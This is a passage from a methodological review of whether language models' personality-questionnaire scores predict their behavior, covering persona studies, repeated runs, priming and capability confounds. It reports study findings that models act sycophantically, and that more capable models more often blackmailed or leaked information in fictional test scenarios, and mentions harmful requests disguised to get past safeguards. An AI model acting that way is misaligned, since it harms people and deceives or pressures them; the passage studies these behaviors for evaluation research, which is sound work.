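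Readers can compare such studies if each one reports the slope, here two cards per point, and the standard deviation of the trait scores. They can also convert a correlation to a different spread. If *u* is the new standard deviation divided by the old one,

converted r = u × r / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

If the extreme personas were replaced with characters who differ as much as people do, *u* would be 0.8/2.0 = 0.4, and the correlation would fall from .71 to .37.

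The conversion works only if the slope and the noise are the same across the range, and extreme personas are a poor way to check this. In the cooperation study, lowering measured agreeableness from about 4.3 to 1 eliminated cooperation in GPT-4o, but this doesn't show what a score of 3 would do. Cooperation might fall steadily or stay high until the description becomes plainly hostile. Testing intermediate levels, like the nine that Serapio-García and colleagues used, would distinguish these patterns. A developer whose characters all score between 3 and 5 needs to know the slope in that range.

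### What the descriptions reveal

Sets of personas can also differ in how much information they give the model about the trait. When a persona includes the adjective "talkative", the model can answer an item about being talkative almost directly from the description. A biography that mentions blogging about aquariums is less direct, because the model has to infer whether its author is outgoing. A list of demographic facts contains even less information about the trait.

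In *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play personas based on either 150 generic biographies of four or five sentences or 1,000 demographic profiles of real people from a large British survey. The profiles listed facts such as age, sex, ethnic background, education, occupation, income and number of children. Each persona completed the Big Five Inventory and eight related scales, a total of 104 items that gave 13 scores.

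With the biographies, Cronbach's alpha was at least .70 for all 13 scores in GPT-4 and for 11 of them in GPT-3.5. With the demographic profiles, only four scores reached .70 in GPT-4 and three in GPT-3.5. The demographic scores also had weaker correlations with the related scales, even though there were more than six times as many personas. Petrov and colleagues used temperature 0, so random sampling can explain little of these differences. A more likely reason is that age and income are only weakly related to personality, so the profiles gave the model little basis for consistent differences between characters, which lowers reliability.

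Petrov and colleagues' scoring may have added some noise. They took the first digit anywhere in a reply as the answer, so a reply that began by restating a scale "from 1 to 5" would have counted as a 1. But they scored both kinds of persona this way, so the noise probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

They also compared each demographic persona with the real person behind it. On the five-point scale, the models' trait scores differed from the person's own scores by 0.62 to 0.63 points on average. Giving everyone the average score would be about as accurate, with an error of roughly 0.62 points if the traits varied as much as in the human data that Sakai and colleagues cite. The models' scores leaned toward socially desirable traits, and the error was larger for people who were less agreeable, less conscientious or more neurotic.

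The results were much better when the characters came from personality profiles rather than demographic ones. In *Evaluating the ability of large language models to emulate personality*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 play real people with a variety of Big Five profiles, and its scores closely matched those people's self-reports. The comparison suggests that GPT-4 can reproduce a personality given in the prompt but can't reliably infer one from demographic facts. A study with demographic profiles could therefore find no link between traits and behavior because the trait scores barely differ, while a study with personality profiles could find a strong link because the prompt contains the trait.

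Personas also tend to change several traits at once. In Petrov and colleagues' data, the Big Five traits correlated with one another much more strongly across biographies than they do across people. Serapio-García and colleagues' results for GPT-4o imply that a trait on one questionnaire had a correlation of about .42 in absolute value with *different* traits on the other. In Han and colleagues' second experiment, conscientiousness scores distinguished the self-regulation persona even more clearly than self-regulation scores did.

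A generally pleasant persona may raise a model's scores for agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness together. If agreeableness scores predict cooperation across personas, the researcher should check whether the other trait scores predict it equally well. If they do, the questionnaire probably measures how likable the persona is, and the study supports no specific claim about agreeableness.

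## Comparing repeated runs of one model

In a repeated-runs design, the researcher runs one model many times with neutral prompts and different settings, and checks whether runs with higher trait scores also show more of the behavior. The prompts leave out character descriptions because even a short one gives the model information about which character to play. For rashness, a link would mean that the model acts more rashly in runs where it describes itself as rash.

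### Pairing questionnaire runs with task runs

When the questionnaire and the task are in separate conversations, researchers usually pair each trait score with the behavior from a run that has the same settings. Kocielnik and colleagues used all 27 combinations of three neutral system prompts, three temperatures (0.2, 0.5 and 0.9) and three seeds. For example, a model's trait score with an empty system prompt, temperature 0.2 and seed 42 goes in the same row as its card choices under those settings. The correlation across a model's 27 rows estimates the link between trait and behavior within that model. The researcher then averages the correlations over models.

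The design is cheap. Kocielnik and colleagues made about 103,000 queries for their whole experiment, including runs with personas, and paid about $200.

### What could carry a link

A model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so the results of two separate runs can be correlated only if a setting they share affects both.

A system prompt can do this because it is part of the input both times. But the three neutral prompts have little to do with risk or honesty, and a link that depends on them is based on three cases, no matter how many runs the researcher adds.

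Temperature can also affect both results for reasons that have little to do with personality. At temperature 1, the model from the earlier example answers a risk-taking item with 4 in 70 percent of runs and with 5 in the rest. Suppose that in the card game it chooses 12 cards with a probability of 60 percent and has only one other choice. Raising the temperature makes the less likely response to both the item and the card game more common.

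| Temperature | Risk-taking score | Average cards if the other choice is 20 | Average cards if the other choice is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 0.5 | 4.2 | 14.5 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 4.3 | 15.2 | 8.8 |

The score and the number of cards rise together in one case and move in opposite directions in the other, depending only on whether the model's second choice is above or below its first. Correlations caused by temperature could easily be positive in some models and negative in others.

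A shared seed gives even less reason to expect a link. To choose a word, the software in effect lays the probabilities of all the options end to end from 0 to 1, draws a random number and takes the option where it falls. A draw of .85 would give a 5 on the questionnaire item and 20 cards in the game if the software listed the smaller number first both times, but 12 cards if it listed 20 before 12. The random numbers used for the two tasks also stop matching as soon as one reply is longer than the other, and hosted models don't always repeat their output even when every setting is the same. Only nine of the 27 combinations therefore differ in a way that could plausibly produce a link, and the three seeds mostly repeat those nine.

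### Twelve models at 27 settings

Han and colleagues paired runs in this way for the main experiment of *The Personality Illusion*. They tested six small instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families, and six large ones: two Llama models, two Qwen models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Each model completed the Big Five and self-regulation questionnaires and four tasks.

The four tasks gave five outcomes. Two were the card game and the moral dilemmas that measure sycophancy. In an implicit-bias task, the model sorted words such as "peace" and "violence" between two social groups, such as Black and White. A score from −1 to 1 measured how strongly the model paired one group with the good words and the other with the bad ones. In an honesty task, the model answered factual questions in one word and rated its confidence from 0 to 10, then saw its answer again and gave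 a second rating. The gap between the first rating and the model's accuracy measured overconfidence, and the gap between the two ratings measured inconsistency.

For each model and outcome, the researchers ran a regression that predicted behavior from the trait scores. They then checked whether each slope had the sign that research on people suggests, such as a positive slope for extraversion and risk-taking. Six traits and five outcomes give 30 slopes per model, and the research on people gave a clear direction for 28 of them.

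About 24 percent of the slopes were significant, and 52 percent of those matched the human direction. The percentages published for each trait are consistent with 84 significant slopes out of 350, with 44 of the 84 matching. If the slopes were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share that matched would be about 42 to 63 percent, which includes the 50 percent expected by chance. Only Qwen3 235B was clearly above chance, with 82 percent of its slopes, significant or not, matching the human direction.

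These figures come from the September 2025 version of the paper. The abstract and lay summary of the version Han and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, give the same conclusions but no percentages. The total of 18 models given there includes the six base models.

The 52 percent figure measures how closely models resemble people, not whether their trait scores predict behavior. If higher agreeableness reliably went with *less* sycophancy in a certain model, its score would still be useful to anyone who knew about the reversal. Han and colleagues also ran regressions of sycophancy on agreeableness in groups of models. The slope was −10.46 for the small models and +6.61 for the large ones, both significant, but only 0.91 for all 12 models together. Because each regression combines several models, it can mix differences between models with differences between runs.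 The results still show that an overall slope near zero can conceal large slopes in opposite directions.

If trait scores and behavior were unrelated, about 5 percent of slopes would be significant at the usual threshold, so 24 percent is more than chance would produce. The associations had no consistent direction, a pattern that temperature effects could leave. Han and colleagues partly guarded against this by letting average behavior differ across temperatures and system prompts, but with three levels of each, the adjustment may be incomplete. To the extent that it works, it also removes the only differences between runs that could produce a real link between trait scores and behavior, leaving mainly the differences between seeds.

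### How little the scores vary

A link is also hard to find with repeated runs because a model describes itself in much the same way every time. In some of Han and colleagues' models, certain trait scores varied too little to analyze. Kocielnik and colleagues tested 11 models across the 27 settings. The standard deviation of a Big Five score within a model averaged between 0.13 and 0.21 points, about a fifth of the spread among people.

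Suppose a trait has a correlation of .20 with behavior across people and affects a model's behavior in exactly the same way. If the spread of trait scores across runs is a fifth of the spread across people, the formula for converting a correlation to a different spread gives about .04 across runs. Detecting a correlation that small with 80 percent power would take about 4,900 runs. With 27 runs, a simple correlation has to reach .38 to be significant, and putting six traits in one regression raises that threshold. A null result under these conditions is therefore very little evidence against a link as strong as the one in people.

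Even the small variation that remains is mostly noise. Kocielnik and colleagues gave each model the Big Five Inventory twice at every combination of settings, once before a task in the same conversation and once in a separate conversation. If the settings affected a model's self-description, the two scores should rise and fall together, but their correlation ranged from .01 for openness to .10 for neuroticism. By the formula for noise, if the settings' effects on neuroticism scores and on behavior had a true correlation of .50, the observed correlation would be at most .16 when the questionnaire and the task are in separate conversations. For openness, it would be at most .05.

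Cronbach's alpha does not detect this variation between runs. The median alpha across the 11 models was respectable, between .69 and .85 for the five traits. But the models answered all 44 items in one block, so a slightly outgoing answer near the start could influence later ones. That would make the items agree within a run, even though the next run at the same settings produces a different score. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude from the alphas that noise can't explain why the Big Five failed to predict behavior. That conclusion is reasonable for some of their runs with personas, where scores were more repeatable, but not for the 27 neutral settings.

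### Questions about the task itself

Kocielnik and colleagues expected narrower questions to predict behavior better. Following the Theory of Planned Behavior, they wrote 13 items about each task, covering attitude toward a strategy, perceived pressure to follow it, perceived control and intention. One item for the card game began "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently", and the model rated its agreement from 1 to 7.

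Every questionnaire came in two versions that named different strategies:

- a loss-averse or a gain-seeking strategy in the card game
- independent judgment or deferring to the user when uncertain, for sycophancy
- unbiased or fast, intuitive categorization, for implicit bias
- calibrated confidence or keeping confidence stable, for honesty

The researchers scored behavior by how well it fitted the named strategy, so each of the 27 settings gave two rows, one for each version, or 54 rows per model and task.

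The 11 models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 2.5 72B, Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V3.1, Phi-4 and Mistral Large. The study gave the questionnaire and task in the same conversation and in separate conversations, and compared the results. It also repeated the experiment with 30 personas in place of the 27 settings. The table gives the average correlations within models.

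| Task | Predictor | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Separate conversations, with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Attitude | .67 | .53 | .38 |
| Sycophancy | Intention | .47 | −.07 | .09 |
| Card game | Intention | .22 | .12 | .10 |
| Implicit bias | Intention | −.59 | −.66 | −.63 |

### One conversation

When the questionnaire came first in the same conversation, the correlations for honesty, sycophancy and the card game averaged .40, close to the .47 that Armitage and Conner found between people's intentions and later behavior. The Big Five correlations were much weaker, at no more than .07 on those tasks. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, three were significant, when about four would be expected by chance, and two of the three ran against the expected direction.

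Most of the .40 comes from the difference between the two versions of the questionnaire. In the sycophancy task, models gave way to the user in none of the dilemmas after questions about independent judgment, and in 43 percent after questions about deferring. On a simple scale from 0 to 1, their behavior fitted independent judgment at 1.00 and deferring at .43. If a model also endorsed independent judgment more strongly than deferring, its 54 rows would form two clusters, one high on both measures and one lower on both. The correlation would be strongly positive even if, within each cluster, behavior fitted no better in runs with stronger intentions.

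Kocielnik and colleagues describe clusters like these for sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. Runs with the same version of the questionnaire showed a gradual relationship between stated intentions and behavior only in the card game, where the overall correlation was .22. For most tasks, the result shows that changing the questions changes both the answers and the behavior, but it gives little information about whether a model's answers track its behavior from run to run.

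The researchers also tried to remove the effect of the wording. For each pair of runs at the same settings, they subtracted the results under one version from the results under the other, then checked whether larger differences in intention went with larger differences in behavior. The correlation was −.02 for sycophancy and .46 for the card game. But the 297 pairs came from all 11 models, so the .46 may mean that some models respond more strongly to wording than others, both in what they report and in how they play.

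The clusters also make the published 95 percent confidence interval for the .40 estimate, .37 to .43, misleadingly narrow. It treats all the rows as independent, although each model mainly contributes one contrast between two versions. When the researchers instead clustered by model, the standardized within-model slope for sycophancy was .53, with an interval from .09 to .98.

The comparison with the Big Five is also uneven. The Big Five questionnaire had a single version that named no strategy, so it could not create two clusters. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge this asymmetry and defend it by saying that being tied to a specific behavior is what they wanted to test. Even so, the gap between .40 and nearly zero combines two advantages of the narrow items, which were closer to the task and also put a strategy into the conversation just before the model had to act.

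The Big Five did show one link to behavior in comparisons between models. Models with higher average neuroticism took less risk in the card game, with a standardized slope of .63 between models and essentially zero across repeated runs of the same model. This was one of eight such tests and used 11 models, so it needs repeating, but the repeated-runs analysis alone would not have shown it.

#### Why the link may be priming

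*Priming* means that earlier material changes a later response. When the card game starts, the input already contains 13 statements about a gain-seeking strategy and the model's ratings of them. These could affect how the model plays even without an instruction to be consistent, because text in which someone endorses a strategy and then follows it is more likely than text in which they endorse it but don't follow it.

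Questions about a gain-seeking strategy worked much like an instruction to take risks. Models turned over an average of 18.9 cards after these questions, compared with 8.1 after questions about a loss-averse strategy and 8.9 when the questionnaire was in a separate conversation.

A questionnaire can have such an effect without mentioning the task. After the Big Five Inventory, which says nothing about cards or moral dilemmas, models turned over 13.2 cards instead of 8.9 and gave way to the user in 17 percent of dilemmas instead of 55 percent, while their implicit bias barely changed. Someone who tested for sycophancy right after a personality questionnaire would have seriously underestimated it.

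Kocielnik and colleagues point out that a link between ratings and behavior in the same conversation could also arise because a compliant model endorses whatever strategy the questionnaire names, so its ratings reflect the prompt rather than a stable tendency. To separate these effects, a researcher could show some models the statements without asking for ratings, and show others the statements with made-up ratings. If behavior followed the made-up ratings, the numbers in the conversation would be influencing it. If reading the statements changed behavior as much as rating them did, rating them would have no additional effect.

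### Two conversations

Putting the task in a new conversation removes all this text. Any remaining link must come from the shared settings or from tendencies the model has in every conversation.

The correlation for sycophancy fell from .47 to −.07. For the card game it fell from .22 to .12, a drop that could be due to chance. The correlation for honesty fell only from .67 to .53, and the one for implicit bias remained strongly negative. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that self-reports can predict behavior that is fixed outside the conversation, for example by training, but not behavior that depends heavily on context.

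The scoring suggests a narrower reading. In separate conversations, the task prompt was the same whichever strategy the questionnaire had named, so the researchers appear to have scored the same behavior twice, once against each strategy. Their regressions support this, because the slope between models was 0.00 for sycophancy, the card game and implicit bias, as it must be if every model's two fit scores add up to the same total.

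If a model defers in 30 percent of dilemmas, its behavior fits independent judgment at .70 and deferring at .30. If it also endorses independent judgment more strongly, the correlation across its rows is positive. A model with the same endorsements that defers in 80 percent of dilemmas gets a negative correlation. The result mainly shows whether the strategy a model endorses more strongly is the one closer to its usual behavior. This is a useful test of whether the self-description is accurate, but either correlation can arise without any variation from run to run. An average of −.07 could also combine strongly positive correlations in some models with strongly negative ones in others.

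On this reading, the correlation for implicit bias is negative because models endorse unbiased categorization more than fast, intuitive categorization, and then sort words in line with stereotypes regardless of what they endorsed. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people whose efforts to suppress a bias make it stronger, but the data can be explained without any such effort. When the researchers compared differences between the two versions, the correlation was slightly positive, at .16, so there is little sign that models show more bias when they express stronger intentions to avoid it.

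The result for honesty depends on a few models. Correlations in separate conversations were .97 for Llama 3.3 70B, .95 for Qwen3 235B and .86 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but no more than .15 for seven of the other eight, so few models were close to the average of .53. The correlation is also harder to interpret than those for the other tasks because the two strategies in the honesty questionnaire are not opposites. A model can report well-calibrated confidence and also keep it stable.

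Across all four tasks, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation after separation. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from .75 to .65, and Llama 3.3 70B rose from .38 to .66. Four models had significantly negative correlations, including Qwen3 235B, which fell from .72 to −.14. Qwen3 235B had matched human expectations well in Han and colleagues' experiment. The questionnaires differed, but the reversal is a reason to doubt that the model's earlier result reflected a general ability to predict its own behavior.

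Kocielnik and colleagues also looked for a rule to explain which correlations persist across separate conversations. For each task, they divided the effect of the questionnaire's wording on the answers by its effect on behavior in the same conversation. The ratio was 0.12 for sycophancy, 0.56 for the card game, 2.05 for honesty and 4.07 for implicit bias, and the correlations in separate conversations increased in size in the same order. It makes sense that behavior that hardly responds to wording would look the same in a new conversation. But four tasks would fall in the same order by chance one time in 24, so the rule needs testing on new tasks.

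### Adding personas

The three neutral system prompts may have been too bland to give a model an identity that lasted across two conversations. To test this, Kocielnik and colleagues replaced the 27 settings with 30 personas at a fixed temperature and seed. They drew 500 descriptions from PersonaHub and picked 30 whose wording differed as much as possible, including a former Olympic discus thrower and a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians.

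The personas made self-descriptions more repeatable. The correlation between scores from two conversations rose from .01 to .61 for openness and from .02 to .33 for extraversion. But none of the nine models that lacked a clearly positive link between self-descriptions and behavior gained one. The two models that already had such a link kept it, but their correlations fell to .40 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and .50 for Llama 3.3 70B. Kocielnik and colleagues warn that a developer who customizes a model with personas may get distinct self-descriptions without distinct behavior.

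The warning is sensible, but this experiment is a weak test of it. Most of the persona descriptions give an occupation or an interest but don't specify temperament. They raised the standard deviation of openness scores within a model from 0.21 to 0.36, but it stayed below 0.20 for the other four traits. People's scores vary several times as much. The narrower questionnaires again came in two versions, so their correlations still mostly reflect the difference between two strategies. A persona can't change that difference much unless it reverses which strategy the model prefers or follows.

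The Big Five results avoid the problem of the two versions, and one of them is more encouraging. With personas and a shared conversation, openness correlated .21 with the number of cards, compared with .06 across the neutral settings. A correlation of .21 is about as strong as a typical link between a broad trait and a single behavior in people. This is only one result among several traits and tasks, and priming could have contributed to it, but openness was the trait that the personas changed most.

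A better test would use one version of each questionnaire and run both the questionnaire and the task many times for each persona, in separate conversations. The researcher would average the runs and correlate the 30 pairs of averages within each model. The same approach would improve a study without personas. Instead of three prompts with almost no content, the researcher could use a hundred ordinary system prompts that operators have written for tutoring, customer service or coding, none of which describe a personality. If some of those prompts make a model more reckless, the hundred pairs of averages would show whether its trait scores change too.

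## Capability and instruction-following as rival explanations

A trait score and a behavior can be correlated because something else affects both. In language models, general capability and instruction-following are likely to do this. *General capability* is what a model's results on many standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics have in common. *Instruction-following* is how reliably a model does what its prompt says, including playing a described character. Capability is mainly a problem in studies that compare models, and instruction-following in studies that compare personas.

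### How capability can create or hide a link

Suppose capability correlates −.6 with scores on a racism questionnaire, because more capable models recognize and reject prejudiced statements. Suppose it also correlates +.6 with biased behavior. If nothing else connects the questionnaire with the behavior, the two will correlate at −.6 × .6 = −.36. Models that reject prejudice on the questionnaire will tend to act with more bias, but their scores won't help predict which of two equally capable models is more biased.

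A *partial correlation* shows what remains after allowing for capability. The researcher uses one regression to predict the trait score from capability and another to predict the behavior, then correlates the prediction errors. The same result comes from

partial r = [r(trait, behavior) − r(trait, capability) × r(behavior, capability)] / √{[1 − r(trait, capability)²] × [1 − r(behavior, capability)²]}

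In the example, the numerator is −.36 − (−.36) = 0, so the partial correlation is zero. If the observed correlation were −.50, the partial correlation would be −.14/.64, or about −.22. Capability can also hide a link between scores and behavior. If the observed correlation were zero, the partial correlation would be .36/.64, or about .56, so among equally capable models, those with higher racism scores would tend to act with more bias.

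The racism results in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* resemble this example because larger models within a family tended to have lower questionnaire scores but larger housing gaps. Capability could affect the gap because each model chose from a list of 20 neighborhoods per city. A model that has no information about those neighborhoods can only guess, so its choices for white and Black users are the same on average. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, had almost no gap.

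To test this explanation, a researcher could measure the capability of all 16 models and calculate the partial correlation controlling for it. The estimate would be imprecise, since a partial correlation of zero would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about −.51 to .51. It would be more direct to ask each model to rank the neighborhoods by income, without mentioning race. Models that can't do this lack the knowledge they would need to discriminate.

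The adjustment also depends on how well the researcher measures capability. If the capability score in the example had a reliability of .7, its correlations with the questionnaire and the behavior would shrink from .6 to about .5 in absolute value. The partial correlation would then be −.14 instead of zero, so part of the false link would remain.

### Which behaviors change with capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) developed a simple way to check whether a behavioral test mostly measures capability. They standardized the scores of 26 chat models on each of 12 ability benchmarks, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of those scores that varied most across models. This sum captured about 71 percent of the variance and served as each model's capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between the models' capability scores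 and their scores on a range of safety benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Better recognition of everyday moral norms | .82 |
| TruthfulQA | Fewer common misconceptions | .81 |
| Discrim-Eval | More equal treatment in decisions about people | .33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Fewer stereotypes | .29 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Less biased answers | −.37 |
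| MACHIAVELLI | Less harmful conduct in text adventure games | −.50 |
| Sycophancy | Less repetition of the user's preferred answer | −.67 |

Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge correlate strongly with capability, while scores on tests of what a model tends to do often don't. They count negative correlations as low because their concern is developers who present gains in capability as gains in safety. But in a study of trait scores, a correlation of −.67 with capability is as much of a problem as +.67. If a trait score correlated .6 with capability, it would correlate about .40 with sycophantic behavior even if nothing else connected the two.

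The choice of metric can greatly affect how strongly a trait score correlates with capability. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of *calibration*, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Across chat models, the Brier score correlated about .96 with accuracy, while a measure that isolates the mismatch between confidence and accuracy correlated only .20. A researcher studying overconfidence should therefore avoid using the Brier score to compare models.

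*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a later study of up to 22 models, suggests that capability can affect different behaviors in opposite ways. It measured capability with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. More capable models completed more retail tasks with a simulated user (a correlation of .60), but they were also more likely to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios (capability correlated −.44 with avoiding those acts).

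The second correlation may not hold for other models. When Wang and colleagues expanded the sample from 21 models to 40, the correlation shrank from −.44 to −.16, although a change of that size could be due to chance. Researchers should therefore measure how capability relates to the criterion task in the models they are studying, rather than rely on a figure from another sample.

### How trait scores change with capability

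Capability can create a link only if it also affects the trait scores. It can do so if weaker models answer some items at random. A model that answers every item at random will average about 3 on a five-point scale. Suppose two models describe themselves identically when they understand an item, with an average of 4.6 for agreeableness and 1.8 for neuroticism, but the weaker one answers half the items at random. Its scores will be about 3.8 and 2.4, so it will appear less agreeable and more neurotic.

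Greater capability or better instruction-following may explain part of the pattern in *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), which collected 11,000 questionnaire responses from each size of Qwen 2.5. Agreeableness and conscientiousness rose with size, and neuroticism generally seemed to fall. *Value Portrait* (2025) found that, within a model family, endorsement varied more from one value to another in larger models, except among the very smallest. Less random answering would also produce this result.

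More capable models also seem better at recognizing what a questionnaire is for. Psychologists use the term *socially desirable responding* for people's tendency to choose answers that make a good impression. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* by varying how many of 100 Big Five items appeared in each prompt. When the number of items per prompt increased from one to 20, GPT-4's conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 to 4.20 and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Across the five traits, its answers moved toward the desirable end by an average of 1.2 human standard deviations.

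A shift of the same size in every model would leave the correlation with behavior unchanged, but this shift was larger in newer or larger models. When the number of items per prompt rose from one to ten, the shift was 1.06 standard deviations in GPT-4 and 0.48 in GPT-3.5, 0.98 in Llama 3 and 0.18 in Llama 2, and 0.62 in Claude 3 Opus and 0.29 in Claude 3 Haiku. These are only three pairs of models, and size can't explain the difference between the two Llama models because both had 70 billion parameters.

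Salecha and colleagues attribute the shift to the models recognizing the test. Given five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for GPT-3.5. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a survey had about the same effect as showing it five items. Paraphrasing the items hardly changed the shift. Reversing their wording reduced the shift in GPT-4 from about 1.2 to 0.54 standard deviations, so a tendency to agree can't be the whole explanation.

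More capable models don't score higher on every desirable trait. In Sakai and colleagues' data, conscientiousness rose from 4.06 in GPT-3.5-turbo to 4.69 in GPT-5, but agreeableness stayed close to 4.25 and extraversion fell from 3.78 to 3.10.

Measurement quality also changes with capability. Serapio-García and colleagues found that two Big Five questionnaires agreed closely in large instruction-tuned models and hardly at all in base models. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* counts the main questionnaire as reliable and valid in only 8 of the 18 models in that study. A study that mixes weak and strong models therefore combines noisy scores with precise ones, and no single reliability coefficient describes both.

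### When a link measures obedience

In a many-personas design, the persona text is a common cause of the trait score and the behavior. A prompt that describes a reckless character can lead the model to agree with reckless statements and to take risks in a game. The score and the behavior then correlate because the model followed the same instruction in both tasks.

Suppose the level of recklessness written into the prompt correlates .9 with the questionnaire score and .7 with risk-taking. If the model only follows the prompt, the score and the behavior will correlate at .9 × .7 = .63. The partial correlation, controlling for the prompted level instead of capability, will be zero. Anyone who has read the prompt can then predict the behavior at least as well without the questionnaire.

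Personas can also change how well a model performs. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) used prompts that asked for a low, medium or high level of each Big Five trait. The prompts reliably moved questionnaire scores toward 1, 3 and 5, and also changed results on capability and safety benchmarks. Most changes in safety were largely independent of changes in capability, except under the prompt for extremely low conscientiousness. A model playing a careless character may make mistakes on any task. To detect this, a researcher can give each persona a short ability test along with the criterion task.

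Even when a model follows a persona instruction, its trait scores may not predict its behavior. In Han and colleagues' experiment, an agreeable persona greatly raised self-reported agreeableness but hardly changed sycophancy. To act in character, the model may need to recognize which response would fit the persona, and this is much easier in some tasks than in others.

### When the items reveal the trait

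Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, examined how much questionnaire answers depend on such recognition. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of four open families: Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS. Each model completed a long and a short questionnaire on ten basic values, such as benevolence and power, and another such pair on the Big Five.

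Song and colleagues measured behavior with *Value Portrait*, which contains 104 realistic requests with five prewritten replies each. In an earlier study, 681 people had rated how closely each reply matched their own thinking. A reply counted as expressing a value or trait if its ratings correlated at least .30 with the raters' scores on that value or trait. Song and colleagues calculated the probability each model assigned to each reply, without having the model write one. A model's score for benevolence, for example, was the average log-probability of the benevolent replies, weighting every request equally.

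They then ranked the values and traits within each model. The two value questionnaires gave similar rankings, with an average correlation of .74, and the two Big Five questionnaires agreed at .77. The rankings from reply probabilities correlated only .28 to .31 with those from the value questionnaires and .11 to .26 with those from the Big Five questionnaires. Each correlation is calculated across ten values or five traits within a single model, so it shows whether a questionnaire identifies that model's most prominent traits, but not whether a model with a higher agreeableness score is more agreeable than another model. A ranking of five traits is also very coarse, and the correlations for individual models ranged from −.80 to .90.

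A long reply has a lower total probability than a short one whatever values it expresses, which could affect the ranking of the values. The gap between the two methods remained when the researchers corrected for length. They also tested the replies with people, whose questionnaire scores did predict which replies matched their thinking, so poor replies alone don't explain the failure in models.

Song and colleagues asked the models whether each item measured a given value or trait. On a scale where 1 means perfect identification, the models averaged .69 to .83 on the four questionnaires but only .09 on the realistic requests and replies. Larger models tended to do better on the questionnaires but not on the requests. This is another way capability can change trait scores without changing behavior.

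The researchers then rewrote 84 items to make the trait less obvious. For instance, they replaced the item about being talkative with one about keeping a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. For the Big Five, the trait an item was meant to measure explained 49 percent of the variation in item scores within a model with the original items and 24 percent with the rewritten ones, and the share fell in all eight models. The drop for values was smaller, from 53 to 43 percent, and could be due to chance.

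The models may have answered the original items consistently because they recognized the trait. But the new items also describe more specific behavior, so they may have less in common with one another. Giving both versions to people would help separate these explanations. If people's answers remained consistent, the models' loss of consistency would more likely come from the missing cues.

Instruction tuning seems to strengthen the effect of the cues. In four pairs of base and tuned models, tuning increased the share of variation explained by an item's target value from 42 to 61 percent on the original items. On the rewritten items, the share stayed at about 45 percent. All four pairs showed the same pattern, but a test on only four pairs could not produce a *p* value below .0625.

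Song and colleagues also gave seven of the models demographic personas, such as an older person or someone with right-wing views. They compared the resulting changes in values with differences between real groups in the European Social Survey, scoring similarity from 1 (the same pattern) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (the opposite pattern). Similarity averaged .60 and .47 for the two value questionnaires but −.03 for reply probabilities. The right-wing persona, for example, scored .70 on the longer questionnaire and −.69 on the replies. The models reproduced known group differences when answering questionnaires about values, but not when choosing between replies to an ordinary request.

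### Separating character from capability

The most direct remedy is to include capability as a covariate. Adding one covariate reduces precision only slightly, about as much as losing one model, but the adjusted correlations remain imprecise when the sample is small. With about 20 models, Wang and colleagues had an 80 percent chance of detecting a partial correlation only if it was .62 or larger. MMLU and GPQA measure knowledge, so adjusting for them may not remove differences in planning or the use of software tools.

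A strong correlation can remain after the adjustment. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm, which tests whether a model carries out harmful tasks, with a separate test of harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. Safety scores on the two tests had a partial correlation of .72 across 19 models, with a 95 percent interval of .17 to .97 when the researchers resampled developers. Both tests measure harmful compliance, though, so a questionnaire would probably correlate less strongly with either.

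A *size ladder* is a series of models from one developer that differ mainly in size. It shows how trait scores and behavior change as capability rises. If the racism score falls and the housing gap grows at each step, size or something that changes with it could explain both. But a ladder rarely has more than four or five models, and it doesn't hold capability constant. To do that, a researcher needs models of similar capability from different developers.

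Equally capable models still behave differently, so trait scores have differences to predict among them. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability, differences between developers accounted for about a third of the variation in how models ranked on avoiding blackmail and leaks, and more than half of the variation in how they ranked on the disguised requests. However, matching models on capability leaves fewer of them to study.

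#### Making the trait harder to recognize

Personas that never name the trait reduce the risk that a link between trait scores and behavior reflects only instruction-following. A researcher can check for remaining clues by asking another model to guess each persona's trait level from its description. However, these personas tend to vary less from one another, as with the demographic profiles that Petrov and colleagues used.

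The same approach works for tasks. In the housing study, each prompt mentioned only one user's race, so no single prompt revealed the comparison. A researcher can give models the task and ask what it measures, as Song and colleagues did with questionnaire items. But a task that is harder to recognize may also be less clearly related to the trait, so researchers need separate evidence that it measures the intended behavior.

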